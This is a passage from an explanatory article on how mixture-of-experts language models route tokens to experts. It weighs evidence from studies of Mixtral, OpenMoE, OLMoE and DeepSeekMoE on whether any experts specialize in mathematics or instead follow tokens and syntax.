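# Whether mixture-of-experts language models have experts for mathematics

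## How a router sends tokens to experts, and what a mathematics expert would be

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them at a time. The basic idea dates from 1991, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), and many of the largest models with public weights now use it.

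Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as mathematics. Training shapes the experts and the routing between them together. Researchers have to measure afterwards how the work is divided, and they disagree about what they find. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, saw no obvious link between topic and expert in their own model, while Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, designed a model with many small experts so that each would specialize more. Some of the disagreement is about what would count as a mathematics expert.

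### From tokens to experts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, symbols. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mixtral, the model that Jiang and colleagues describe) that starts out as a representation of the token and changes from layer to layer. A layer does two things to it. Attention brings in information from the other tokens that the model can see, and then a feedforward network works on each token's hidden state separately. Leaving out some rescaling, if h is the hidden state that enters the layer and h′ the one that leaves it:

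u = Attention(h) + h

h′ = FFN(u) + u

The "+ h" and "+ u" mean that each step adds a correction to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The feedforward network (FFN) expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original length. In Mixtral, the longer list has 14,336 numbers, each the activation of one "neuron".

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention unchanged but replaces the single feedforward network with several, called experts, which have the same form but different weights. Mixtral has 8 experts in each of its 32 layers and runs 2 of them per token, so each token uses about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters.

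The component that chooses is the router, and it is surprisingly small: a single matrix, W_g. Multiplying a token's hidden state x by that matrix gives one score per expert, the logit. Top-k routing runs the k experts with the highest logits and skips the others. Mixtral's rule for turning logits into weights is

G(x) = Softmax(TopK(x · W_g))

TopK leaves the k highest logits alone and sets the rest to minus infinity. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the skipped experts get a weight of exactly zero and the others get weights that sum to one. These weights are the gate values. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

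y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

If four experts have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the router selects the experts with logits 2 and 1. Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, their gate values are 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73 and 2.72/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.27. The layer adds 0.73 times the first expert's output to 0.27 times the second's, and does not compute the outputs of the other two.

Some models apply the softmax to all the logits and then drop the experts that weren't selected. The formula of Dai and colleagues does this. With the same four logits, it gives gate values of 0.64 and 0.24, which sum to 0.88 because the softmax also gave weight to the skipped experts. Many newer models rescale the selected experts' gate values. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts* that when the router spreads its scores widely, the top few gate values can sum to far less than one, which shrinks the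 layer's output unnecessarily. (They count DeepSeek among the models that rescale, but the 2024 formula has no such step.) Both methods pick the same experts in the same proportions, but they can produce different gating scores, which are the totals of each expert's gate values over a body of text. Gating scores are one common way to decide which experts matter for mathematics.

### A fresh choice for every token at every layer

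Each layer has its own router and its own experts. Expert 5 in layer 10 has no special relation to expert 5 in layer 11, because the numbers are only positions in a list. Each router chooses again for every token. When Mixtral processes a solution 100 tokens long, its 32 routers make 3,200 choices in total, each among the 28 possible pairs of experts in a layer.

So no single "mathematics expert" processes a problem from start to finish. At most, a model could have a set of experts, some in each layer, to which the router sends mathematical tokens more often than other tokens. Even then, much of any proof is words like "the", "suppose" and "then", and the router isn't instructed to send those words to the same experts as the equations.

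The router's input is the token's hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that, because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar logits. Tokens with quite different hidden states can also end up with the same experts. In the early layers a hidden state mostly reflects which token it belongs to, and in later layers it carries more of the context, so the same word can go to different experts in different texts. Any preference for mathematics in the routing has to come from something in the hidden states that sets mathematics apart, which could be the subject matter but could also be the digits and the LaTeX.

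### Fine-grained experts, shared experts and load balancing

With only 8 experts in a layer, each has to handle a broad mix of text. An alternative is to use many small experts, called fine-grained experts, instead of a few large ones. Dai and colleagues split each expert into m smaller ones, each with 1/m of the neurons, and run m times as many per token. With m = 4, a layer of 8 experts that runs 2 per token becomes a layer of 32 that runs 8. The number of parameters and the computation per token stay the same, but the router can choose from many more combinations of experts.

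Designers have since gone far in this direction. The counts below come from Jiang and colleagues, Li's survey, and *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Share run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
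| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |

Dai and colleagues also set aside a few shared experts, which run for every token. The others, called routed experts, run only when the router picks them. The shared experts are meant to learn what is useful for all text, such as common grammar, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. To keep the amount of computation steady, the layer runs one fewer routed expert per token for each shared one. A model can have many small experts without any shared ones, however. Li notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B has none.

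Without correction, a router tends to send more tokens early in training to a few experts that happen to do well at first. Those experts get most of the training and improve, so the router sends them even more tokens, and the other experts hardly learn anything. Uneven routing also slows large models, which spread their experts over many processors, because one overloaded processor holds up the whole layer. Load balancing addresses both problems by pushing the router during training to spread tokens evenly over the experts.

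The usual form is an extra penalty that training tries to keep small alongside the model's prediction errors. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it as

LBL = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one. If the router spreads tokens perfectly evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4 and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If it sends everything to one expert with full confidence, the penalty is 4.

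The penalty's effect on mathematics experts depends on the set of tokens over which it balances the load. Training systems split each large batch of text among many processors, and most compute the penalty separately on each small portion. Qiu and colleagues explain that a portion may hold only a few sequences, often all from one domain (a labelled kind of text, such as mathematics, code or medicine). If they are all mathematics, the penalty pushes the router to spread mathematics over every expert in the layer, which discourages specialization. When Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty over the whole batch instead, their models' experts specialized by domain much more clearly. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models that balance over the whole batch. Instead of using the penalty, DeepSeek-V3 adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score, which favors neglected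 experts over busy ones. If one model has no mathematics experts, that may therefore reflect how its developers balanced the load more than a general property of mixture-of-experts models.

### Used more, needed, or enough

People who say that a model has mathematics experts may mean any of three things:

1. The router picks these experts more often for mathematics than for other text.
2. The model gets worse at mathematics without them.
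3. The model can still do mathematics with these experts and no other routed experts.

None of these follows from another, and they take different experiments to check.

Checking how an expert is used only requires counting tokens. Lasy and colleagues measure use with the expert routing preference, which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from a domain, divided by that domain's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. If 10% of all tokens are mathematics and 30% of an expert's tokens are, its preference for mathematics is 3, even though 70% of its tokens come from other domains.

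Suppose 10,000 tokens, 1,000 of them mathematics, pass through a layer that runs 8 of its 64 experts per token. Our expert receives the average load of 1,250 tokens, of which 375 are mathematics and 875 are not. It handles 37.5% of the mathematical tokens and just under 10% of the rest, so the router does treat mathematics differently. But deleting this expert as "the mathematics one" would also take it away from 875 tokens that have nothing to do with mathematics.

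An expert's preference also depends on how much of the text is mathematics. The highest possible preference, for an expert that receives only mathematical tokens, is 10 when mathematics makes up 10% of the text and 2 when it makes up 50%. If we ran our expert on a half-mathematics sample, with the router behaving exactly as before, its preference would fall from 3 to about 1.6, while the mathematical share of its tokens would rise from 30% to 79%. It is therefore risky to compare preferences between papers that used different text.

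Experimenters can test whether a model needs an expert by deleting it or by silencing it. If they delete the top expert in the earlier example with four logits, the router picks the experts with logits 1 and 0 instead, and their gate values are again 0.73 and 0.27. If they silence the top expert, they set its output to zero while the router still chooses it. No other expert replaces it, so the layer produces only 0.27 times the second expert's output. Deleting an expert can therefore seem harmless even when silencing it does damage, because the substitute may be good enough.

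How often an expert runs on a kind of token is a poor guide to how much the model needs it. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) looked for experts that run only on image tokens in models that take both pictures and text. In Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL, a load-balancing bias had created most of them, and turning it off cut their number from 144 to 53. That left 3.2% of Kimi-VL's experts image-only, the same share as in Google's Gemma-4. Silencing every expert at the image positions then lowered Kimi-VL's score by 3.8 points and Gemma-4's by 25.5, so the two models relied on their experts to very different degrees. There is no obvious reason why mathematics should be different, so knowing which experts run on equations isn't enough to establish whether the model needs them.

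Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) use two terms in *What Gets Activated* that reflect this distinction. "Domain experts" are those the router prefers for a domain, though they may also do other work. "Driver experts" are those whose routing scores change the model's output the most when researchers nudge them. This is closer to need but not the same, because a nudge leaves the expert in place and the new output can be a different wording of the same correct answer.

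An expert can also be needed for mathematics without having a preference for it. A shared expert runs on every token, so its preference is exactly 1 for every subject, yet removing it might severely damage the model's mathematics along with its French and other abilities. Such an expert isn't specific to mathematics, so a convincing test of need has to show that removing an expert harms mathematics more than other abilities.

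No single expert could sustain a model on its own, so the question is whether a set of experts is enough for mathematics. Expert pruning tests this by deleting the other routed experts, keeping the attention layers and any shared experts, and measuring how well the model still does mathematics. The test needs a control, because if a random half of the experts does mathematics nearly as well as the half picked for it, the picking has achieved little. Success wouldn't show that the remaining experts do only mathematics. Lasy and colleagues make this point about a result for code, where a model that had lost half its experts kept most of its quality. They note that the remaining experts clearly take part in writing code but may do plenty of other things.

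The practical reason to want a mathematics-only part is to save memory. Mixtral computes with 13 billion parameters per token, but whoever runs it has to keep all 47 billion loaded because the next token may need any of them. Based on the published dimensions, about 45 billion of those parameters are in the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed half the neurons inside the experts of several models and cut the models' GPU memory use by 36–43%, though they were trying to preserve a mixture of abilities, not mathematics alone.

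## The view that routing follows tokens and syntax

The first researchers to study where routers send text mostly found experts for commas, verbs or numerals, and several concluded that experts for subjects did not exist. On this view, a router groups tokens by their identity or grammatical role, and a text's subject affects routing only indirectly, because different subjects use different tokens. If a model has no mathematics experts, it is not possible to save memory by keeping only those experts.

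A router like that can still produce an expert that looks mathematical. Suppose it sends every equals sign to one expert, whatever the surrounding text, and sends nothing else there. Suppose also that 1,000 of 10,000 tokens are mathematics, and that equals signs make up 5% of the tokens in mathematics and 0.5% of the tokens elsewhere. The expert then receives 50 equals signs from mathematics and 45 from everything else. Mathematics supplies 53% of the expert's tokens but only 10% of all tokens, so the expert's routing preference for mathematics is 5.3. By a count of use it is a strong mathematics expert, even though the router selects it only for equals signs.

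### Experts for punctuation, verbs and numbers

*ST-MoE* (2022) includes an early list of the kinds of tokens that experts handle. Its model has an encoder, which reads a text with blanks in it, and a decoder, which writes the missing words. Each has six mixture-of-experts layers, with 32 experts per layer. The researchers ran a batch of text through the model and recorded which tokens went to which experts. In the encoder, they found experts that mostly handled punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, or words for color and position. One expert handled numbers. A sample of its tokens includes "37", "25", "Seven" and "2012", but also "who", "we" and "lower". Numbers are common in news reports too, so there is no reason to think this expert had much to do with mathematics.

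The researchers picked these examples by hand, and many other experts showed no clear pattern. They found no meaningful specialization in the decoder. To measure how evenly the encoder and decoder each spread the markers that stand for blanks across their experts, they used entropy, which reaches 3.5 when 32 experts share the tokens equally. Entropy was 3.4 in every decoder layer and between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder.

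Experts in a multilingual version of the model didn't specialize by language either. English "for" and French "pour" went to the same expert. *ST-MoE* attributes this to load balancing within groups of two to four sequences, the same effect that Qiu and colleagues later found for domains.

The paper also supports the token view by citing other researchers who replaced the learned router with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns tokens to experts without training. Their models performed competitively. If a model can do well with arbitrary routing, training puts little pressure on it to divide tokens among experts by subject.

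### Mixtral's test on The Pile

In January 2024, Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialize in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. They ran parts of The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, through Mixtral. At layers 0, 15 and 31 (the first, a middle one and the last), they measured the share of each part's tokens that went to each expert. Random routing would give each of the 8 experts about one eighth.

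ArXiv papers, biomedical abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers from PhilPapers produced very similar distributions at all three layers. If the model had mathematics experts, the ArXiv distribution would probably stand out, because ArXiv hosts a great deal of research mathematics and its papers are in LaTeX.

Only DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated exercises, looked different, and Jiang and colleagues call the difference marginal. They think it probably arose because the text is synthetic and covers little of natural language. The difference was clearest at the first and last layers, which fits their explanation because the hidden state there is closest to the token the model has just read or is about to write. But the exercises differ from the other text in both wording and subject, so the subject may also have contributed. ArXiv papers are mostly prose and span many disciplines,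 which would make any preference for mathematics harder to detect.

Jiang and colleagues then colored the tokens in samples of Python code, mathematics and English by the expert that the router ranked first. Words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often went through one expert even though each consists of several tokens, and the indentation in code always went to the same experts. They concluded that the choice of expert seemed to follow syntax more than domain. This was an impression from a few samples in what they call a small analysis. Researchers repeated the Pile test in 2026 on gpt-oss-20b.

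They also measured how often two consecutive tokens have the same first-choice expert. If the router picked among the 8 experts at random, this would happen 12.5% of the time.

| Text | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 14.1% | 28.4% | 19.7% |
| ArXiv | 14.0% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| GitHub (code) | 14.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% |
| PhilPapers | 13.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Wikipedia (English) | 14.4% | 23.6% | 25.3% |

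In layer 15, about 72% of pairs of consecutive tokens in mathematics exercises go to different experts, and the rate is nearly the same for code and ArXiv papers. If one expert in that layer handled mathematics, consecutive tokens in an exercise would almost always share it. Across all the layers, consecutive tokens shared an expert less often in DM Mathematics than in the other text.

The 28.4% repeat rate at layer 15 is more than twice the chance rate, which also isn't what one would expect if routing depended only on tokens. The router at that layer responds to something neighboring tokens have in common, probably the context that attention has added to their hidden states by then. At layer 0, repeats are close to chance. The layer 15 effect appears in philosophy text as well as in mathematics.

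### OpenMoE and expert 21

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made a fuller case for routing by token. They trained a family of open models from scratch and studied their routing. The main model has 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and runs 2 per token, alongside an ordinary feedforward network that every token uses.

They began with broad categories of text. Text from different parts of RedPajama, an open training collection, spread almost evenly over the experts, although expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more text from books. Routing didn't separate four programming languages either, but it did separate human languages to some extent. Simplified and Traditional Chinese both went more often to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean both went more often to expert 14. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations grouped by type of task, routing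 showed a clearer pattern for mathematics than for most other types.

Xue and colleagues attribute the apparent specialization in mathematics to tokens. Different human languages mostly use different tokens, and mathematical tasks contain more special tokens than other tasks do. To test this explanation, they tracked individual tokens across many contexts. The tokens "ed" and "an" each went overwhelmingly to the same few experts, whether "ed" ended "preferred" or "led" and whether "an" was an article or the beginning of "another". They called this "context-independent specialization".

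They then listed the ten most common tokens for several experts. Expert 31's list includes "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30's includes "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21, the one used most for mathematics and code in the majority of their plots, received "=", "and" and newlines especially often. These tokens are more frequent in mathematics and code, and Xue and colleagues took this to be the reason the expert appeared to specialize in both.

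This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Newlines are also among the top tokens of expert 0, so they can't be what distinguishes expert 21. More importantly, a list of common tokens can't show whether the router would send an equals sign to a different expert if the subject changed. The evidence from "ed" and "an" is better because it covers many contexts, but a word ending is a poor proxy for a symbol whose meaning differs between equations and code.

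### How early the routing settles

Xue and colleagues also compared checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. The routing of "ed" and "an" was almost identical in all of them, even those saved after the team had cut code from 52% of the training data to 20% or less and replaced a mixture of training tasks, which included filling in blanks, with next-token prediction.

Their explanation is that early routing choices reinforce themselves. An expert trained on a token helps the model predict what follows it. If the router sends the token to an expert that hasn't been trained on it, prediction errors rise, and training pushes the router back to its old choice. They infer that the routing probably settles around the warm-up phase at the start of training. But the checkpoints they released are 200 billion tokens apart, so comparing them can't show the timing that precisely.

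If they are right, the router makes its choices before the model has learned enough to distinguish a proof from a recipe, so those choices can depend on little except the tokens. They also suggest that developers could remove the trainable router after the warm-up.

Experts can keep changing after the router has settled. Zhou and colleagues analyzed OpenMoE's checkpoints and ranked the experts and the individual neurons inside them by how much they contributed to the model's computation. From one checkpoint to the next, the expert rankings had a median correlation of 0.92 and the neuron rankings 0.84. The neurons kept reorganizing even in periods when at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts. An expert that always receives the equals signs could therefore still learn later in training to process them differently in a proof than in a program.

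### Why Mixtral differs from OpenMoE

Xue and colleagues followed individual tokens through two other models and found the same strong token preferences in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. Dai and colleagues designed DeepSeek-MoE, which has 64 small routed experts per layer, to make experts specialize. If routing by token were a weakness of older designs that better ones have overcome, one would expect the opposite result.

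They suspect that the difference comes from upcycling. To upcycle a model, developers take an ordinary trained model, copy the feedforward network in each layer several times to make the experts, add routers and train further. The experts in each layer start out identical, so the router's choice makes no difference at first, and the experts may stay similar. The hidden states also already carry a good deal of meaning, so the new router isn't limited to token identity, as a router is at the start of training from scratch.

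The evidence that Mistral AI upcycled Mixtral is circumstantial. Xue and colleagues cite a post on X and say only that upcycling is probable. Jiang and colleagues state that Mixtral has the same architecture as the company's earlier dense model, Mistral 7B, except for the experts, which is what upcycling would produce. Wang and colleagues consider upcycling the likely reason for Mixtral's weak specialization.

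If the suspicion is correct, Mixtral's flat distributions are weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general. A model whose experts are near-copies of each other would have no experts for mathematics and few strong ones for other subjects. The OLMoE paper reports much clearer differences between domains in its model, which was trained from scratch, than in Mixtral.

Upcycling can't explain why OpenMoE had no clear domain experts, since it was also trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues attribute its context-independent routing to insufficient training. OpenMoE scored 26.2% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. A model that has learned so little about academic subjects can hardly route by them. But DeepSeek-MoE is more capable and also has token preferences, so insufficient training is at most part of the explanation.

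### Parts of speech in six models

Mixtral's developers had only suggested that routing follows syntax. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (December 2024) tested the idea on Mixtral and five other models in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. They took 5,000 English sentences from OntoNotes, a corpus with grammatical labels, and gave each token the part of speech of its word, so both pieces of "humanities" count as nouns. Then they recorded which experts each router selected.

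For each layer and part of speech, they measured the share of traffic that went to the busiest experts, counting as many experts as the model runs per token. In Mixtral, this is the share of verb traffic that went to the two busiest experts for verbs. An even spread over the eight experts would give 25%. The table shows averages over all layers and lists number tokens separately because they matter most for mathematics. The last column is from a second experiment.

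| Model | Experts run | Even spread | Average part of speech | Numbers | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 25.0% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25.0% | 50.2% | 48.9% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 48.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 43.6% | 48.8% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 6.7% | 38.9% | 43.5% | 0.82 |
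| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0.75 |

Every model concentrates each part of speech in a few experts. Punctuation is the most concentrated, with 2 of the 16 experts in one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE receiving 84.5% of it. Of the six models, Mixtral exceeds an even spread by the fewest percentage points, which agrees with what Xue and colleagues saw. In DeepSeek-MoE, about half of the number tokens go to 6 of the 64 experts in a layer, five times the even share. An expert could easily receive a larger share of mathematical text than of other text simply because mathematical text contains more numbers.

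In the second experiment, Antoine and colleagues tried to predict a token's part of speech from its route alone. For Mixtral, the route is a list of 64 expert numbers, two for each of 32 layers. They trained a small neural network on two thirds of the tokens to choose among 15 part-of-speech labels, then tested it on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 0.75 for OLMoE to 0.89 for Phi-3.5-MoE. Always guessing "noun", the most common label, would score 0.18, so the route contains a lot of grammatical information.

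That doesn't establish that the router responds to grammar. A lookup of each word's most common part of speech scores 0.91, better than any of the routes. The same words could also appear in both the training and test data, so the network might have learned to recognize particular words from their routes and then supplied their usual labels. To separate grammar from token identity, one would have to compare how words such as "book" are routed when they are nouns and when they are verbs.

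The study provides less evidence about formulas, because only 82 of its 116,379 tokens are symbols and its sentences come from ordinary English. It also covers only text given to the models, so it doesn't test routing while a model generates its own solution to a problem.

### What context adds

Several months before the part-of-speech study, Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024) challenged the idea that routing ignores context in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*. They used Switch Transformers, encoder-decoder models with 8 to 128 experts per layer, and word pairs that people had rated for similarity in particular sentences. They measured how similarly the router treated the two words of each pair, first in isolation and then in their sentences. If routing depended only on the tokens, adding the sentences wouldn't bring the router's similarity scores any closer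 to the human ratings.

In the encoder, the average correlation with the ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.38. In the decoder, it rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, but that average includes large changes in opposite directions. The decoder's correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.26 with 128 experts and fell from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32. Arnold and colleagues concluded that token identity is the stable basis of routing and that context refines it. They warned that the result may not apply to models that only predict the next token, as most language models now do.

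In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested one such model, gpt-oss-20b, on the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming. The first layer sent the word to largely the same experts both times, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The strict token view, that a token goes to the same experts wherever it appears, therefore fails for this model beyond the early layers.

Routing in recent models still visibly reflects tokens. *Self-Routing* (2026) describes models that use part of the hidden state as the routing scores, without a separate router matrix. It lists the 20 most common tokens for each expert, based on about 4.5 million tokens of web text. From the middle layers onward, the lists grouped into punctuation, function words, numbers and pieces of words. As with expert 21, though, this method can only find patterns in tokens. An expert that handled "the" and "of" mainly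 in proofs would have the same list as one that handled them mainly in novels.

Comparing the same tokens across subjects avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues did this for neurons in six models, using mathematics, code, medicine, chat and Chinese text. Tokens that occur in every domain accounted for part of the overlap between each domain's most important neurons. But most of the difference between domains remained among these shared tokens.

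## The view that models with many small experts have experts for mathematics

Most of the models in the early routing studies had between 8 and 32 experts per layer. With so few, every expert has to handle a mixture of subjects, so a lack of mathematics experts is unsurprising. Some researchers therefore think that some experts will specialize in mathematics once a layer has enough small experts. There is good evidence that routers in such models route technical text differently from other text, but much less evidence that the experts they select are necessary or sufficient for mathematics.

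### Why small experts should specialize

Dai and colleagues started from two problems with large experts. The first, which they call knowledge hybridity, is that one expert has to store many kinds of knowledge in the same weights. In a layer with 8 or 16 experts, the expert that receives equations probably also receives chemistry, source code and much else. The second, knowledge redundancy, is that several experts learn the same things, because they all need some common knowledge whatever tokens they receive.

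Smaller experts are meant to solve the first problem and shared experts the second. Using shared experts lets the routed experts specialize more narrowly.

The split also gives the router many more options. A layer that runs 2 of 16 experts per token has 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs. If each expert becomes four smaller ones, the layer runs 8 of 64, which allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. Dai and colleagues made one of the 64 a shared expert in their test model, so the router picks 7 of the other 63, which still allows 553,270,671 combinations.

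These numbers only show what a router could do, and it could use its billions of combinations to make fine distinctions between kinds of punctuation. The numbers also don't imply that any single expert specializes in mathematics. A model might process a proof with a combination of experts that it uses for nothing else, while using each of those experts for physics or code in other combinations. Such a model would have a distinctive route for mathematics, but removing any expert on that route would also harm its performance in other subjects.

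### Whether small experts can replace each other

Dai and colleagues tested their design, DeepSeekMoE, on a model with 2 billion parameters, which they trained on 100 billion tokens. They also trained a model of an older design, GShard, with 16 full-size experts, 2 of which run per token. They measured each model's loss on The Pile. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. DeepSeekMoE reached 1.808 and GShard 1.867. A GShard model with experts 1.5 times as large also reached 1.808, so it could be fairly compared with DeepSeekMoE in tests of what happens when experts are missing.

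In one of these tests, Dai and colleagues blocked a share of the experts for each token, starting with those the router scored highest, and let the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more in DeepSeekMoE than in the enlarged GShard. They concluded that DeepSeekMoE's routed experts are less redundant. Specialization should produce this result, because other experts can't easily replace one that does something they don't. But an expert for commas would be as hard to replace as an expert for calculus. The blocked experts also differed from token to token, so the test can't show what any particular expert does.

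They then removed the shared expert and ran one more routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 16% to 9%. A dense model with a tenth of the parameters did better, with a loss of 2.060. Some of the increase may have occurred because the rest of the network had adapted to the shared expert's output, which was always present in training. Still, anyone who wanted to cut such a model down to its mathematics experts would have to keep the shared one.

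DeepSeekMoE also had about the same loss as GShard when it used only 4 routed experts per token instead of 7. A new model, trained from the start with only 3 routed experts per token plus the shared expert, still beat GShard, even though it had half as many active expert parameters. Dai and colleagues took these results as a sign that the router selects the relevant knowledge more precisely.

All of these tests measured the loss on The Pile as a whole, without measuring mathematics separately. Dai and colleagues reported mathematics scores for a larger model with 16 billion parameters. It solved 18.8% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 4.3% of MATH, a set of competition problems. A dense model with 7 billion parameters and the same training data solved 17.4% and 3.3%. The design evidently doesn't hurt performance on mathematics, but these scores don't show which experts the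 model uses for mathematics.

### Where OLMoE sends scientific papers

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, measured routing by domain in a model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of them active for each token. Their measure, domain specialization, is

specialization(expert i, domain D) = (tokens from D that go to expert i) / (all tokens from D)

If the router chose at random, every expert would receive 8/64 = 12.5% of the tokens from every domain. For an expert with an average load, routing preference is domain specialization divided by 12.5%, so a specialization of 50% is a preference of 4, and the highest possible preference is 8.

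Muennighoff and colleagues found many experts that received well above or below 12.5% of the tokens from distinctive kinds of text. The most extreme was the first expert in layer 0, which received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers. In layer 7, the experts that received a lot of arXiv text often also received a lot of GitHub code. The model spread tokens from ordinary web pages much more evenly over the experts.

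The arXiv result is difficult to explain by token identity alone. Most tokens in a scientific paper are ordinary English words. If nearly all of them go to one expert, while tokens in web text are spread across many, the router must be sending words such as "the" to different experts depending on the surrounding text. This is surprising in layer 0, where the hidden state mostly reflects the token itself, but attention has already added some context before the hidden state reaches the router.

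On the same measure, by contrast, Mixtral's experts stayed close to chance in every layer and domain. Chance is 25% for Mixtral because it runs 2 of its 8 experts. Like Xue and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that upcycling is the reason for Mixtral's result. The contrast therefore can't show that having more experts causes specialization, because OLMoE was also trained from scratch.

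Muennighoff and colleagues tried a shared expert, found that it didn't help, and left it out of OLMoE. OLMoE's experts still differ by domain, so the half of Dai and colleagues' argument that concerns shared experts doesn't seem to be needed to explain why.

OLMoE also provides better evidence than OpenMoE about when routing settles, because Muennighoff and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens rather than every 200 billion. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the router's choices were already the same as at the end, against 12.5% by chance. After 40% of training, up to about 80% were the same. This mostly supports Xue and colleagues' view that routers settle early, but a good part of the routing had not yet settled when the model had learned enough to distinguish mathematical text from other text.

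It is unclear how much this specialization has to do with mathematics. ArXiv is the closest to mathematics of the domains that Muennighoff and colleagues discuss, but it also contains physics, computer science and other fields. When they measured the routing at the end of pretraining, OLMoE had experts for arXiv papers but solved only 3% of the word problems in GSM8K. They then trained it on instructions that included almost 99,000 mathematics examples. Its score rose to 40.5%, while its pattern of expert use stayed about the same.

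### Experts for mathematical vocabulary

Muennighoff and colleagues also measured vocabulary specialization, which is the share of a token's occurrences that go to a particular expert. In this case they counted only the router's first choice. Here are some of the tokens that various experts in layer 7 received most reliably from a sample of web text:

| Expert | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 | brother, daughter, father, husband |
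| 4 | sq, YR, PCR, median |
| 7 | Jesus, God, Holy, Quran |
| 23 | Therefore, So, And, But |
| 43 | Iraq, Lebanon, Singapore, western |

Expert 4 is one of the experts that the router often picks for both arXiv papers and GitHub code. When the researchers sorted by the token the model was about to write instead of the one it had just read, Expert 4's list included "GHz", "pixels", "cm" and "=". They think it specializes in measurements. Measurements are much more common in scientific papers than in novels, which would explain why the router seldom picks this expert for books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain specialization and vocabulary specialization are closely linked, because domains differ in the words they use.

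This is close to what Xue and colleagues concluded about expert 21 in OpenMoE, but syntax doesn't fully explain the lists. "Jesus" and "Iraq" are both proper names, yet they go to different experts, so at least some of OLMoE's experts group words by meaning. Similarly, there could be experts for mathematical words. These would be useful in mathematics, but they would also run on an engineering report or the statistics in a newspaper.

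In later layers, OLMoE's routing depends more on the token the model is about to write than on the one it has just read, so looking only at an expert's input can hide what the expert does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes expert 17 in OLMoE's layer 15, which makes mostly closing brackets more likely. Judged only by context, it would look like a mathematics expert, because it is active in passages of dense LaTeX with nested subscripts, matrix symbols and operators. It receives all kinds of tokens, so its input scores as almost unspecialized on the paper's scale, while its output scores as more specialized.

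Without the expert that closes brackets, the model might write broken LaTeX formulas, but that expert isn't doing algebra. Counting how often experts run on mathematical text can't distinguish it from an expert that is.

### Tuning only the experts that mathematics uses

In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (July 2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek tried to improve a model at a task by training only the experts that the task uses. They worked with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed experts and 2 shared experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and runs 6 of the routed experts per token.

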